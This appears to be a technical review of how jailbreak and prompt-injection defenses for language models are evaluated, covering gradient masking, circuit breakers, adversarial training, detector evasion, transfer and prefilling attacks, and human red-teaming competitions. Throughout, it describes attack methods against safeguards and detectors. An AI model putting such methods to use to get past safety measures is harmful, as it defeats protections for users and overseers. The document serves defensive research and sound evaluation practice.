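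The jump from about 55% to 100% needs careful interpretation because the attacker gets 20 chances per request. If every reply had a 9.6% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, at least one of the 20 would be harmful for 87% of requests, with no improvement in the attack. The true effect would be smaller, because real replies to the same request aren't independent and some requests are harder than others. But extra replies alone can still raise the success rate, so the 100% isn't directly comparable with the original 9.6%. The middle row is comparable, and it shows that the first two changes alone multiplied the success rate by 3.6 on Mistral and by 5.4 on Llama 3. It remains unclear whether circuit breakers lower the chance that any single attempt succeeds, because Schwinn and Geisler don't report the new attack's single-reply success rate on undefended models.

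It is harder to tell whether circuit breakers mask gradients. If the gradients had pointed in useless directions, signed gradient descent would have failed too, because it relies entirely on those directions. At most, the defense made the size of the gradients misleading, which an ordinary optimiser handles badly. Zou and colleagues observed that the defense often makes representations much longer, which could have this effect. But most of the improvement may have come from starting with the row of x's, in which case the gradients were fine and the original attack was set up badly. Schwinn and Geisler changed the optimiser and the starting point together, so their results don't show how much each change helped.

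The original paper's result on image attacks deserves similar doubt. Zou and colleagues applied circuit breakers to a model that accepts images and attacked it with 1,000 steps of PGD, changing each pixel by at most 32 of 255 brightness levels. Compliance was 14.3%, compared with 91.0% without the defense. They presented this as robustness that image classifiers had never achieved without losing much accuracy. Schwinn and Geisler retested only the text models, but the same kind of optimiser problem could easily affect an attack on pixels.

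### From embeddings to text

Schwinn and Geisler call the embedding-space attack unrealistic for proprietary models and recommend it as a sanity check. They used it to refute the claim that circuit breakers resist unlimited embedding-space attacks, but they didn't show that a text prompt can defeat circuit breakers.

In the one-dimensional example with tokens at 0, 1 and 3, suppose the model complies only when the embedding lies between 1.4 and 1.6. An attacker who can choose any number easily finds 1.5, but no token falls in that range, so the weakness in embedding space can't be exploited through text.

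The attack by Li and colleagues comes close to this situation. It moves the embeddings of the request so little that the nearest tokens are still the original ones, so converting the successful vectors to text returns the original request unchanged. The vectors show that the model can produce the harmful answer, but they don't help a tester write a better prompt.

The reverse inference is valid. If no embedding vectors defeat a model, then no text of the same length and position does either. This is why the original claim about circuit breakers was so strong, and why developers have good reason to try for robustness in the embedding space. But a failed attack can't establish that no such vectors exist.

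Testers did find text attacks that worked against circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler mentioned that others were already finding jailbreaks by hand. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (February 2025) addresses one of the earlier obstacles, the attack's objective. Attacks usually try to make one fixed string likely, whereas the paper's subtitle describes its objective as adaptive, distributional and semantic. REINFORCE is a standard reinforcement learning method that samples several outputs, scores each one, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An attack with this kind of objective can account for the different ways a particular model might comply, including responses that begin with words the attacker would never have chosen.

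In October 2025, about fifteen months after the embedding-space result, Nasr and colleagues published a reinforcement learning attack that searches real text and had a 100% success rate against circuit breakers. The suspicion raised by that earlier result was therefore correct for text as well.

Continuous inputs also broke Vicuna before text attacks did. But two cases aren't many, and they are the kind that people hear about. If a model had weaknesses in the embedding space but none in text, researchers would keep failing to find a text attack, and nobody could tell whether none existed or the researchers hadn't tried hard enough.

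### Continuous adversarial training

Training provides a different kind of evidence. If weaknesses in the embedding space were unrelated to weaknesses in text, repairing the embedding-space ones wouldn't help with the text ones. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), again including Schwinn, tested this in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*.

Adversarial training was the image defense that remained effective, but it takes a lot of compute for language models. An earlier method, R2D2, trained a model against GCG and needed 2,565 forward passes for each attack. Xhonneux and colleagues replaced GCG with ten steps of signed gradient descent on the embeddings of the request. They estimate that this reduced the compute for the whole training process by a factor of at least 299.

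For each harmful request $x$, the attack looks for a small change $\delta$ to the embeddings that makes a harmful reply $\hat{y}$ more likely. The training then adjusts the weights so that, with the change in place, the model prefers a refusal $y$:

$$\min_\theta\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

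Here $f_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives a reply. The last term covers ordinary conversations, marked $u$, in which $y$ is a normal helpful answer. Without this term, the model could learn to refuse everything. A second version of the method needs no ordinary conversations because its loss guards against this by keeping the trained model close to the original.

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters and tested them with GCG, PAIR and another text attack, AutoDAN, on 40 requests from HarmBench. Average robustness rose considerably on every model, although the training included no text attacks. After training, PAIR succeeded against Zephyr 7B 10% of the time, compared with 40% for the R2D2 version. Phi-3-mini, trained with the second method, resisted all three attacks on all 40 requests. When they ran the second method on Gemma 2B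 without the embedding-space attack, robustness did not improve, so the improvement depended on that attack. Weaknesses in the embedding space and in text evidently have something in common.

The link is weaker than these results might suggest. During training, each embedding could move by only 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding. Usually no other token's embedding is that close, so robustness within that distance doesn't guarantee robustness to even a single token swap. The training did help against GCG, but that is an empirical finding about these models. It also doesn't show how they would fare against an attack that can move embeddings without limit, like the one that broke circuit breakers.

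Xhonneux and colleagues also compared the losses that embedding-space attacks and GCG reached on several versions of Gemma 2B. They report a correlation of 0.99 with a p-value of 0.0075 and conclude that continuous attacks could be a low-compute substitute for GCG in evaluations. These numbers are consistent with a sample of only four models, because the p-value for a sample of that size equals one minus the correlation. All four would be variants of the same small model with different training settings. The correlation could help a developer choose between such settings, but it is weak evidence that an unfamiliar defense that resists one attack will also resist the other.

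Training with a single attack step instead of ten gave similar robustness. Image researchers would be wary of that result because one-step training led the Inception network to mask its gradients. A long embedding-space attack from several starting points would show whether the one-step model also masks its gradients.

Some of the remaining weaknesses had nothing to do with small changes to embeddings. The harmful requests in the training data are nearly all commands. While chatting with their models and the R2D2 model, Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the models tended to refuse commands but answer the same requests when phrased as polite questions, whether or not the requests were harmful. For example, the R2D2 model refused a command to tell a story but told one when asked politely.

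## Does it signal masking when attacks without gradients beat attacks with them?

One warning sign of gradient masking in image defenses is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. Full access to the model should never hurt the attacker, so testers suspect that the gradient was misleading.

With text too, a white-box attacker can always set the gradient aside and run the black-box attack. Chen and colleagues apply this premise to language models when they argue that less informed attackers should not be stronger than adaptive white-box ones. But a stronger black-box attack suggests masking only if the gradient attack is close to the best that a white-box attacker can do, which is usually true of PGD but often not of GCG.

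Full access to a model can help an attacker who doesn't use gradients. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes the method that won a 2024 competition. The organisers had trained five copies of Llama 2 7B, each to comply with any harmful request that ended in a secret string of 5 to 15 tokens. Competitors had the weights and had to find the strings. Andriushchenko and colleagues guessed that this training had moved the embeddings of the secret tokens unusually far, so they compared the five embedding tables and kept only the tokens whose embeddings differed most. This cut about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models and 480 for the fifth, few enough for a random search. The strings they found without gradients scored −30.2 in total, where lower is better, compared with −29.2 for the runner-up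 and −37.5 for the real secret strings. Their competition entry did slightly better because it used gradients on some of the models, but most of the benefit of white-box access came from reading the weights.

### Gradient attacks also lose on undefended models

For jailbreaks, Andriushchenko and colleagues put the harmful request into a fixed template that tells the model how to begin its answer and which phrases to avoid. They then append a 25-token suffix and improve it by random search. Each iteration changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position and keeps the change if it makes the model more likely to open its reply with a chosen word of agreement. The attack doesn't need gradients, but it does need the probabilities of output tokens, which some companies provide to customers. It runs for up to 10,000 iterations, with up to ten restarts. An optional step called self-transfer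 starts the search from a suffix that already worked on an easier request.

They tested the attack on 50 AdvBench requests and counted a success only if GPT-4 gave the reply the highest score for harm:

| Model | Template alone | With random search | With random search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |

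The cited success rate for GCG on Llama 2 7B is 54%. The model had its ordinary safety training and a system prompt with instructions to answer safely, but no separate defense. If a gradient-free attack doing better than GCG were a reliable sign of masking, it would mean that Llama 2 masks its gradients as released. That is possible in principle, because safety training is a kind of defense. But ARCA also missed most of the known solutions on GPT-2, which had no safety training.

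Whether the sign appears also depends on which gradient-free attack the tester picks. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests to the same Llama 2 model, and TAP, a related attack that explores several rewordings in parallel, succeeded on 4%. A tester who compared GCG with these two would have found that GCG, the gradient attack, succeeded much more often.

The random search had a carefully written template and a good starting suffix, and GCG had neither, so the gap between 54% and 100% doesn't measure what the gradient contributes either. Separating these advantages from the effect of the gradient would require running GCG with the same template and starting suffix. The ablation of I²-GCG came closer to isolating that effect because it changed only how tokens were chosen. The attack succeeded less often when it used the gradient to choose them, but a filter was in place.

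### Comparing both attacks with and without the defense

Since gradient attacks often lose anyway, a tester has to find out whether the defense made them lose by more. This takes four measurements: each attack on the undefended model, and each attack on the defended one. With invented numbers, two defenses might give these results:

| Attack | No defense | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|---|
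| Gradient attack | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Gradient-free attack | 70% | 68% | 10% |

The gradient-free attack already leads by 30 points on the undefended model, so its lead on a defended model is no surprise. Defense A stopped the gradient attack but barely affected the gradient-free one. Jailbreaks still exist for at least 68% of requests, so the gradient attack's 5% success rate understates how vulnerable the model is. Defense B is harder to interpret. It may have removed most of the jailbreaks, or only made them harder for both attacks to find, in which case a third attack could still succeed on every request.

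Even the result for defense A doesn't prove masking. The defense might have made the gradient less useful, but it might also block the kind of text that GCG produces, or the attack's objective might no longer lead to a successful jailbreak. To isolate the gradient's effect, a tester has to compare gradient-guided and random search on both the defended and undefended models, using the same template, starting suffix, objective and number of trials. Pandya and colleagues made this comparison only on the defended models.

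The comparison also needs attacks that work reasonably well on the undefended model. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, ran the standard HarmBench attacks on Gemma 2 2B before adding any defense. GCG succeeded about 2% of the time and PAIR about 4%. Neither rate can fall far enough for the comparison to be informative, so a tester would have to strengthen both attacks first.

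Small samples are another problem. With 100 separate requests per measurement, the standard error of the difference between 70% and 68% is about 6.5 points, so the true fall could be as large as 15 points. Using the same requests for both attacks, with and without the defense, helps because the tester can check whether the gradient-free attack still succeeds on the requests where the defense stopped the gradient attack.

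The original evaluation of circuit breakers tested GCG, which uses gradients, and PAIR, which doesn't, on models with and without the defense. GCG did better than PAIR on both undefended models and worse on both defended ones. Both attacks succeeded less often against the defended models, so these results couldn't settle whether the defense worked. But the reversal was a good reason not to take GCG's low success rates as an estimate of how vulnerable the defended models were, and a reinforcement learning attack later succeeded every time. The reversal doesn't establish masking, because the two attacks differ in more than their use of gradients: PAIR rewords the request, while GCG only adds a suffix.

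### R2D2 had learned to refuse one kind of prompt

*HarmBench* (2024), which introduced the collection of requests, also proposed R2D2, the adversarial training method that uses GCG. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack strings. At each of 500 training steps, it updates eight of them with five steps of GCG against the current model. If the updates are spread evenly, each string gets about 110 GCG steps, compared with 500 in a normal attack. Even so, full GCG attacks succeeded on the trained model only 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B.

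Gradient-free attacks did much better. The first three rows below are HarmBench results, with different requests and a different judge from the other four, which Andriushchenko and colleagues measured:

| Attack on R2D2 | Uses gradients | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 6% |
| PAIR | No | 48% |
| TAP | No | 61% |
| Standard template | No | 8% |
| Standard template, random search and self-transfer | No | 12% |
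| In-context template | No | 90% |
| In-context template and random search | No | 100% |

On the image checklist, 6% against 100% would be alarming. But masked gradients can't directly explain why random search, which doesn't use gradients either, reached only 12% with the standard template. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that R2D2 had learned to refuse a particular structure, a request followed by an adversarial suffix, so they wrote a different template that includes an example of a harmful answer for the model to imitate. This template worked on 45 of the 50 requests without any search, and random search solved the other five. The same template is less effective on Llama 2, so it seems to exploit something specific to R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed different responses to commands and polite questions, which suggests a similar narrowness.

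The training may also have masked the gradient for suffixes. The 12% doesn't rule this out, because a random search that keeps only improvements also stalls if the probability it measures hardly changes. But masking isn't needed to explain the new template's high success rate.

*HarmBench* partly compares R2D2 with the undefended model. R2D2 improved robustness against every attack in the test, but more against some than others. Attacks with and without gradients therefore both succeeded less often, as with defense B, and the uneven improvement hints that the training did not generalise. The paper suggests that training might need several different attacks.

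### RPO was broken without showing the sign

A defense can fail almost completely and still show little difference between the two kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues broke RPO, which relies on a protective prompt, 98% of the time with reinforcement learning and 96% of the time with gradients. A tester who looked only for this sign would have had no reason for suspicion.

The lack of a gap makes sense because RPO doesn't change the model's weights or add a component that would block gradients. Its protective prompt is ordinary text at a fixed position, so an attacker can compute gradients through it as through any other part of the input. Nasr and colleagues also observed no measurable difference in which types of attack worked with and without prompting defenses such as RPO.

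Gradient attacks on text are generally unreliable, but this one shows they can work well on a particular system. Even if GCG does badly on an undefended model, it won't necessarily fail on every defended one.

### JBShield resisted GCG until the objective changed

JBShield looks for jailbreaks in a model's internal representations. It computes a toxic score, which measures how strongly a prompt's representation resembles those of harmful requests, and a jailbreak score, which measures how strongly it resembles those of known jailbreaks. It flags a prompt only when both scores exceed their thresholds. Its developers reported a 0% success rate for attacks based on GCG, including a version they had adapted to the defense.

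*Revisiting JBShield* (May 2026) retested it on Llama 3 8B. Standard GCG again produced no suffixes that evaded the detector. The paper then kept GCG's gradient-guided search, with a budget of 600 iterations, and changed what it optimised. An attack counted as successful if the model gave a harmful answer and the detector didn't flag the prompt:

| What the attack tried to reduce | Suffixes above the toxic threshold | ASR |
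|---|---|---|
| The model's tendency to refuse | 93–98% | 1.0–6.1% |
| The jailbreak score | 100% | 0% |
| The toxic score | 0% | 50.0% |
| The tendency to refuse and the toxic score | 0–1% | 40.6–53.4% |

The last attack, JB-GCG, never got the jailbreak score below its threshold, but it didn't need to, because one low score is enough to avoid an alarm. JBShield's second component adjusts the model's representations to steer it towards a safe answer. With that component in place, JB-GCG succeeded 23.5% to 30.7% of the time.

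The percentages leave out requests for which the search produced no candidate suffix. The best run succeeded with 53.4% of 88 suffixes, or 47 of the 100 requests. Reducing the toxic score alone succeeded with 50% of 94 suffixes, which is also 47. The paper concludes that an attack must target both the refusal and the detector, but on these figures targeting the refusal may have added nothing.

All these attacks had the same access to gradients, and changing the loss raised the success rate from almost zero to about half. The original result therefore reflects an unsuitable objective. A tester who looked only at the older attacks could easily have suspected gradient masking instead, because the detector caught 98% of GCG prompts but only 77% of prompts from PAIR, which doesn't use gradients.

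The same pattern appears in Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), the defense that the paper proposes as a replacement. RTV measures a prompt's representations at three layers and five token positions and flags combinations that are unusual for both harmless and plainly harmful prompts. The best adaptive gradient attack succeeded only 7% of the time, yet RTV missed 42% of a fixed set of PAIR prompts, which nobody had designed to evade it. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a prompt that evades the detector may still fail to get a harmful answer. But when an attack designed with full knowledge of the defense seems to do worse than one designed without any, the tester should check the first attack for mistakes.

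Its objective does contain a possible mistake. The simpler of the two adaptive attacks on RTV minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\cos(r_{18}, h_{18}) + \frac{\lambda}{d^2(x) + 10^{-6}},$$

where the first term is meant to suppress refusal at layer 18 and $d(x)$ is the distance between the prompt's measurements and those of typical harmless prompts. The second term is supposed to make the attack look harmless. But the fraction gets smaller as $d$ grows, so minimising it pushes the prompt away from the harmless ones. The attack that reached 7% has the same term. In a pilot test of five values for the weight $\lambda$, the smallest one worked best, as would happen if the term were getting in the way.

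This may be a misprint. The formula for one of the attacks on JBShield also appears to have the wrong sign, but that attack still lowered the detector's score. If the code for the RTV attack matches the formula, though, the 7% is very weak evidence of how robust RTV is.

### Fixed templates and random sampling

For images, gradient masking is also suspected when a one-step attack beats an iterative one, or when random sampling finds errors that gradients miss. For text, the closest equivalent of the first sign is a fixed template beating an optimiser. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their template alone succeeded on every request to GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 86% for GCG in an earlier paper. On R2D2, the in-context template had a 90% success rate, compared with 6% for GCG.

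These results don't mean the same thing as they do for images. An iterative image attack can start by taking the same step as the one-step attack, but GCG starts without the template and can't practically reach it by changing tokens in a suffix. Andriushchenko and colleagues had already refined the template's rules one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the "single step" includes optimisation that doesn't appear in the attack budget.

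The attacks rank in the expected order when both start from the same place. Random search improved on the template alone in every row of the table for Llama and Gemma. The starting point mattered a lot for GPT-4o. The standard template never worked on it, and adding random search helped little. A template written for GPT-4o succeeded 72% of the time, and random search with self-transfer raised this to 100%. If a search started from a template and ended with a lower success rate than the template alone, the tester would have good reason to look for a fault. The fault might be in the objective, though, since a suffix that makes a word of agreement more likely can still lead to a useless answer.

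Random search scores each trial and builds on what worked, whereas the random sampling in the image test draws each point independently. Random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, but a random change to a few tokens may not, because a single word can change the meaning of a request.

Language models also usually choose their output tokens partly at random, so an attacker who keeps sending the same prompt may eventually get a harmful answer without searching for a better prompt. A gradient attack judged on one reply could lose to this attacker even with perfect gradients. To compare them fairly, the tester therefore needs to allow both attacks the same number of replies per request.

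### Transfer attacks

A transfer attack needs no gradients from the target, but the attacker may have used gradients from the model they built it on. In the image experiment by Papernot and colleagues, such an attack succeeded more often than the direct attack on the target, which revealed masking.

Outside testers can't make this comparison for most proprietary language models because they can't run a gradient attack on them directly. When a paper lists a GCG result for GPT-3.5 or Claude, the suffix came from another model. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite a 4% success rate for GCG on Claude 2.0, while their own template with a suffix from GPT-4 reached 100%. Both are transfer attacks, so the difference isn't evidence about Claude's gradients.

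They also tried suffixes from GPT-4 on other Claude models of 2023 and 2024, with several attempts per request. For comparison, they ran a prefilling attack:

| Target | Transfer from GPT-4 | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 100% |

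The 100% attack success rate for Claude 2.1 is less certain, because the judge wrongly marked several of its replies as harmful and the attack needed up to 100 attempts. But on Claude 3 Opus, every transferred attack failed and every prefilled attack succeeded. Failed transfer is therefore poor evidence of robustness. An optimised suffix can depend on details of the model it came from, such as its tokeniser, so it can fail on another model merely because the two models differ.

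Successful transfer shows that two models share a weakness, plausibly because developers train on overlapping web text and use similar examples of refusals. If two models have learned to refuse with similar openings, a prompt that rules out those openings may work on both. The template does this, so it may have contributed more than the suffix to the success on Claude. Either way, the result would be stronger evidence of what the models have in common than of a defense in one of them.

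Transfer is most informative between two versions of the same model, one with the defense and one without. Suppose a direct gradient attack on the defended version succeeds 5% of the time, but strings built on the undefended version succeed against the defended one 30% of the time. The two versions have the same tokeniser and nearly the same training, so their shared habits do little to explain the result. The direct attack has missed strings that work. The tester can restart the direct attack from the transferred strings. If the attack improves them, the gradient was usable and the original starting point was bad, which is largely what Checkpoint-GCG showed for SecAlign and StruQ.

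### What recent defense papers report

The evaluations of two recent defenses include few of these comparisons. The RTV paper tests gradient attacks that target the defense, but its gradient-free attacks are fixed prompts. Easley and Farquhar cite the 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues only to explain why they limited a competing method's training settings, which was to avoid shattering its gradients. They don't run the corresponding checks on their own defense.

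That defense, LIRA, trains a model to represent a disguised harmful instruction the same way as a plain one that it would refuse. A stronger version, AdLIRA, alternates between training the early layers to get around the defense and training the middle layers to counter those changes. On Gemma 2 9B, AdLIRA reduced the success rate of PEZ, a gradient attack that produces real tokens, from 57.1% to 1.5%. The attacker controlled 60 tokens and had ten tries per request. The success rate of an embedding-space attack fell from 95.3% to 49.2%.

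These are with-and-without comparisons, but both attacks use gradients. Easley and Farquhar left out attacks that paraphrase the request because they found that successful paraphrases mostly hid the attacker's intention and made the answers less useful. They see where to draw the line on such requests as a matter of policy. That is reasonable for paraphrasing, but it doesn't apply to a random search over the same 60 tokens that PEZ controls. Such a search would have shown whether the 1.5% reflects a lack of working strings or a gradient that no longer leads to them.

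The embedding-space result can't fill this gap, because the 49.2% is the success rate of a deliberately weakened attack. Easley and Farquhar intended the attack as an upper bound on what any attacker could achieve, but they made it discard every component of the gradient smaller than 0.000002. They report that without this restriction, embedding-space attacks nearly always succeeded against all the methods they tested.

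The choice of restriction matters too. A defense that made every gradient a thousand times smaller could stop this attack completely without removing any of the inputs that defeat the model, which is gradient masking. Easley and Farquhar don't report how large the gradients were before and after training, so it is unclear how much of AdLIRA's advantage comes from smaller gradients.

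## What does it show when human red-teamers succeed where automated attacks fail?

A red-teamer attacks a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. If red-teamers get past a defense that automated attacks couldn't beat, the automated attacks have missed inputs that work. Masked gradients are one of several possible reasons.

This sign isn't on the checklist from image research, because people were very bad at fooling image classifiers by hand. The attacker has to pick a tiny change for each of many thousands of pixels, and PGD computes a direction for all of them at once. Nasr and colleagues point out that this was unusual, since in most of computer security people find the best attacks with help from software, except where the task reduces to simple search, as in password cracking. People still contributed to image research by writing a new attack program for each defense.

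A human red-teamer who reads a refusal can often guess what caused it and rephrase the whole request, whereas GCG changes one token of a suffix at a time. But *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that people often fail to find the unnatural but effective strings that white-box attacks discover. People and algorithms search different sets of inputs, so either can succeed where the other fails.

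### Professional red-teamers against six automated attacks

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared human and automated attacks on four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. One version uses circuit breakers. Another uses LAT, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal representations, and a third uses DERTA, which trains a model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. The fourth, CYGNET, is a proprietary model from the company Gray Swan that also uses circuit breaking.

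Most of the red-teamers had already tested at least three leading language models before release. They worked through a chat window, without access to weights or token probabilities. Each person had 30 minutes per request, and up to three people tried the same request independently. The automated attacks ran with their default settings and could send only one message. GCG and AutoPrompt use gradients, while the other four, including PAIR, need only the model's outputs. The table gives success rates on 240 HarmBench requests:

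| Attack | Circuit breakers | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| At least one of the six automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0% |
| GCG | 2.9% | 2.9% | 35.0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 5.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% | 0% |

CYGNET's developers reported its automated figures and may have used a different system prompt, so those figures aren't directly comparable with the human one. For the other three defenses, lenient judging doesn't explain why humans succeeded more often. An attack counted as a success only if GPT-4o and one reviewer agreed that the reply was harmful, and for human attacks the red-teamer had to agree too.

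The number of turns could explain much of the gap between human and automated attacks. Of the successful human jailbreaks, 91.62% took more than one turn. People broke about 71% of requests on average across the four defenses, so their single-message successes cover only about 6% of requests. The six automated attacks combined exceeded 6% on each of the three open models. But people would probably have exceeded it too if they had been limited to one message, since they had little reason to fit everything into one when they could hold a conversation. Li and colleagues suggest this restriction as a future experiment.

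The human red-teamers also adapted to each defense. Several noticed that the circuit-breaker model's replies turned to gibberish when certain words came up, so they avoided those words. One red-teamer had relied on a trick against CYGNET, found that it hardly ever worked on LAT, and switched to another. The automated attacks were not adjusted in this way, so the comparison is partly between adaptive and generic attacks.

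The six automated attacks of 2024 failed because they were too weak. Gradient masking can't be the main explanation, because the four attacks that use no gradients also did badly, with none exceeding a 6% success rate against circuit breakers or LAT. Automated attacks can exploit the weaknesses of circuit breakers, since the reinforcement learning attack by Nasr and colleagues later succeeded on every HarmBench request they tried.

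A second experiment shows how much time can matter. It used a model trained with RMU, a method meant to remove hazardous biological knowledge. The red-teamers weren't biosecurity experts and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so Li and colleagues removed the time limit and stopped after 240 hours of work on 43 questions, or about five and a half hours per question. With the extra time, the red-teamers beat the six automated attacks combined, which kept their default settings, by 25.6 percentage points.

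Li and colleagues warn against reading their results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that people are better attackers. They also note that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks they ran.

### A competition with more than 500 participants

Nasr and colleagues compared human red-teamers to a much stronger automated attack, the evolutionary search they had used against most of the twelve defenses. They ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote prompt injections for AgentDojo tasks, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised their injections. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense.

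The competition and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common, each combining a task with a model and a defense:

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search attack, up to 800 queries | 69% |

Multiple turns can't explain this gap, because participants and the search attack each planted a single text. Gradient masking can't explain it either, because the search attack doesn't use gradients.

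The best participant led the search attack by only 75% to 69%, or about two of the 29 scenarios. Only three people tried every scenario, and the search attack beat the other two. Choosing the best of three people after seeing the results also favours the humans, because the search attack ran only once per scenario. The participants didn't spend equal effort on each scenario, which further complicates the comparison.

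### Why a pooled score is so high

The 100% counts a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded. Suppose that each of $n$ people has an independent chance $p$ of breaking a scenario. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 500 people each have an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%. The pooled score can therefore be almost perfect even when each person nearly always fails. Fewer than 500 people usually attempted each scenario, but even with 200, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%.

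Restarting the automated attack would help it in the same way. If every run had a 69% chance of success on every scenario, two independent runs would break 90% of scenarios and three would break 97%. If instead the search had no chance on the scenarios it missed, restarting would gain nothing. Nasr and colleagues expect restarts to help considerably, because results varied a lot between runs.

Independence is a strong assumption for people as well, and another competition, held over three weeks on the Gray Swan Arena platform, shows that it can be far from true. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the final reply.

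Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts. Spread evenly over 37 scenarios, that is about 324 attempts each. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken about 80% of the scenarios (roughly 30). They broke 13 (35.1%), so the successes must have clustered in certain scenarios, probably because some were much easier and participants reused attacks that had already worked. Only 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, but participants broke all 37 of its scenarios.

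A pooled human score can't be compared with the result of one automated run, because the pooled score shows whether anyone in a large group found a working attack, while the single run shows how often one search finds one. For a fair comparison, the tester would have to give both sides the same number of independent attackers and attempts, or compare the typical person with the typical run. The human attacks would still take longer, because people write prompts slowly and a program can send thousands.

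### Defended systems with higher success rates

Dividing successes by submissions avoids pooling but creates other problems. For five defenses, Nasr and colleagues ran the same task with and without the defense on six models each. In 17 of these 30 comparisons, a larger share of submissions succeeded against the defended system. The share was lower in ten and the same in three. Some of the largest changes were:

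| Defense | Model | Success per submission without defense | With defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| PromptGuard | Grok 4 | 1.5% | 8.9% |
| Protect AI detector | Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 12.8% | 32.5% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| Spotlighting | Grok 4 | 10.9% | 2.7% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 5.3% | 12.0% |
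| Prompt sandwiching | Grok 4 | 14.3% | 7.8% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 11.1% | 0.4% |

Spotlighting and sandwiching change the prompt, so they could conceivably make a model easier to attack. But PromptGuard and the Protect AI detector are filters. A filter can block a text that would have worked, but it can hardly make the same text more effective against the model behind it, so the people attacking the defended systems probably submitted different texts.

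The competition's rules could easily have produced such differences. Each success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, and the shortest successful text in each challenge won $200, so participants who had succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. Each version counts as another success or failure, so a few persistent people can shift the success rate a lot. The defended and undefended challenges also used the same task, so someone who had solved one could try the same text on the other. Nasr and colleagues add that many submissions may have come from inexperienced participants or from people who sent the same text repeatedly, possibly with a script.

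The same doubts apply when a defense appears to work. Attack success rates were lower with MELON on five of six models, in one case falling from 11.1% to 0.4%. MELON may have stopped many ordinary attacks, but participants still produced 69 successful injections against it. To measure its effect, the organisers could have randomly assigned participants to the defended or undefended system and counted how many in each group succeeded within a fixed number of attempts.

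### Finding out why the automated attack failed

A confirmed human success shows that the automated evaluation overstated the defense's robustness on that request. The automated attack may have missed the text that worked because the defense masks gradients, or because the attack can't produce that kind of text, optimises the wrong objective, or had too few tries.

The successful text itself can help to separate these causes. It is a test case with a known answer, like those that Carlini and colleagues built for GPT-2, but on the defended model and with a harmful target. A tester with white-box access could use it as follows:

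1. Check whether the attack could have produced the text at all. If the person reworded the request over several turns and the attack only adds a suffix, the search space is enough to explain the failure.
2. Compute the attack's loss on the successful text. If the loss is no lower than on texts that failed, the objective doesn't recognise success. A person may, for instance, have obtained a harmful answer that doesn't begin with GCG's target string.
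3. If the loss is low, replace a few tokens of the text and start the attack from this damaged version. If the attack repairs it, the original run probably had a bad starting point or too few tries.
4. If the attack can't repair it, test for masking by comparing gradient-guided swaps with random ones, with and without the defense.

An automated attack can fail for more than one reason. A multi-turn jailbreak may lie outside GCG's search space on a model whose gradients are also masked, and a tester who attributed GCG's failure to the search space alone would miss the masking. To detect the masking, the tester would have to look for a successful jailbreak that GCG could have produced.

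The dataset Li and colleagues released could be used for such tests. It contains 537 successful multi-turn jailbreaks, with the red-teamers' notes on tactics but without the models' replies. The defenses they tested, except CYGNET, are open, so a tester could compute the losses directly.

### Automated attackers have become stronger

In 2025, human red-teamers didn't always outperform automated attacks. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on 30 security challenges from the company Dreadnode. Automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, although only 5.2% of attacks used automation. Participants chose whether to automate, so the gap may partly reflect more skilled participants automating more often, or participants automating the challenges that suited it. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* cites a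 separate 2025 finding that the most capable language models matched experienced human red-teamers.

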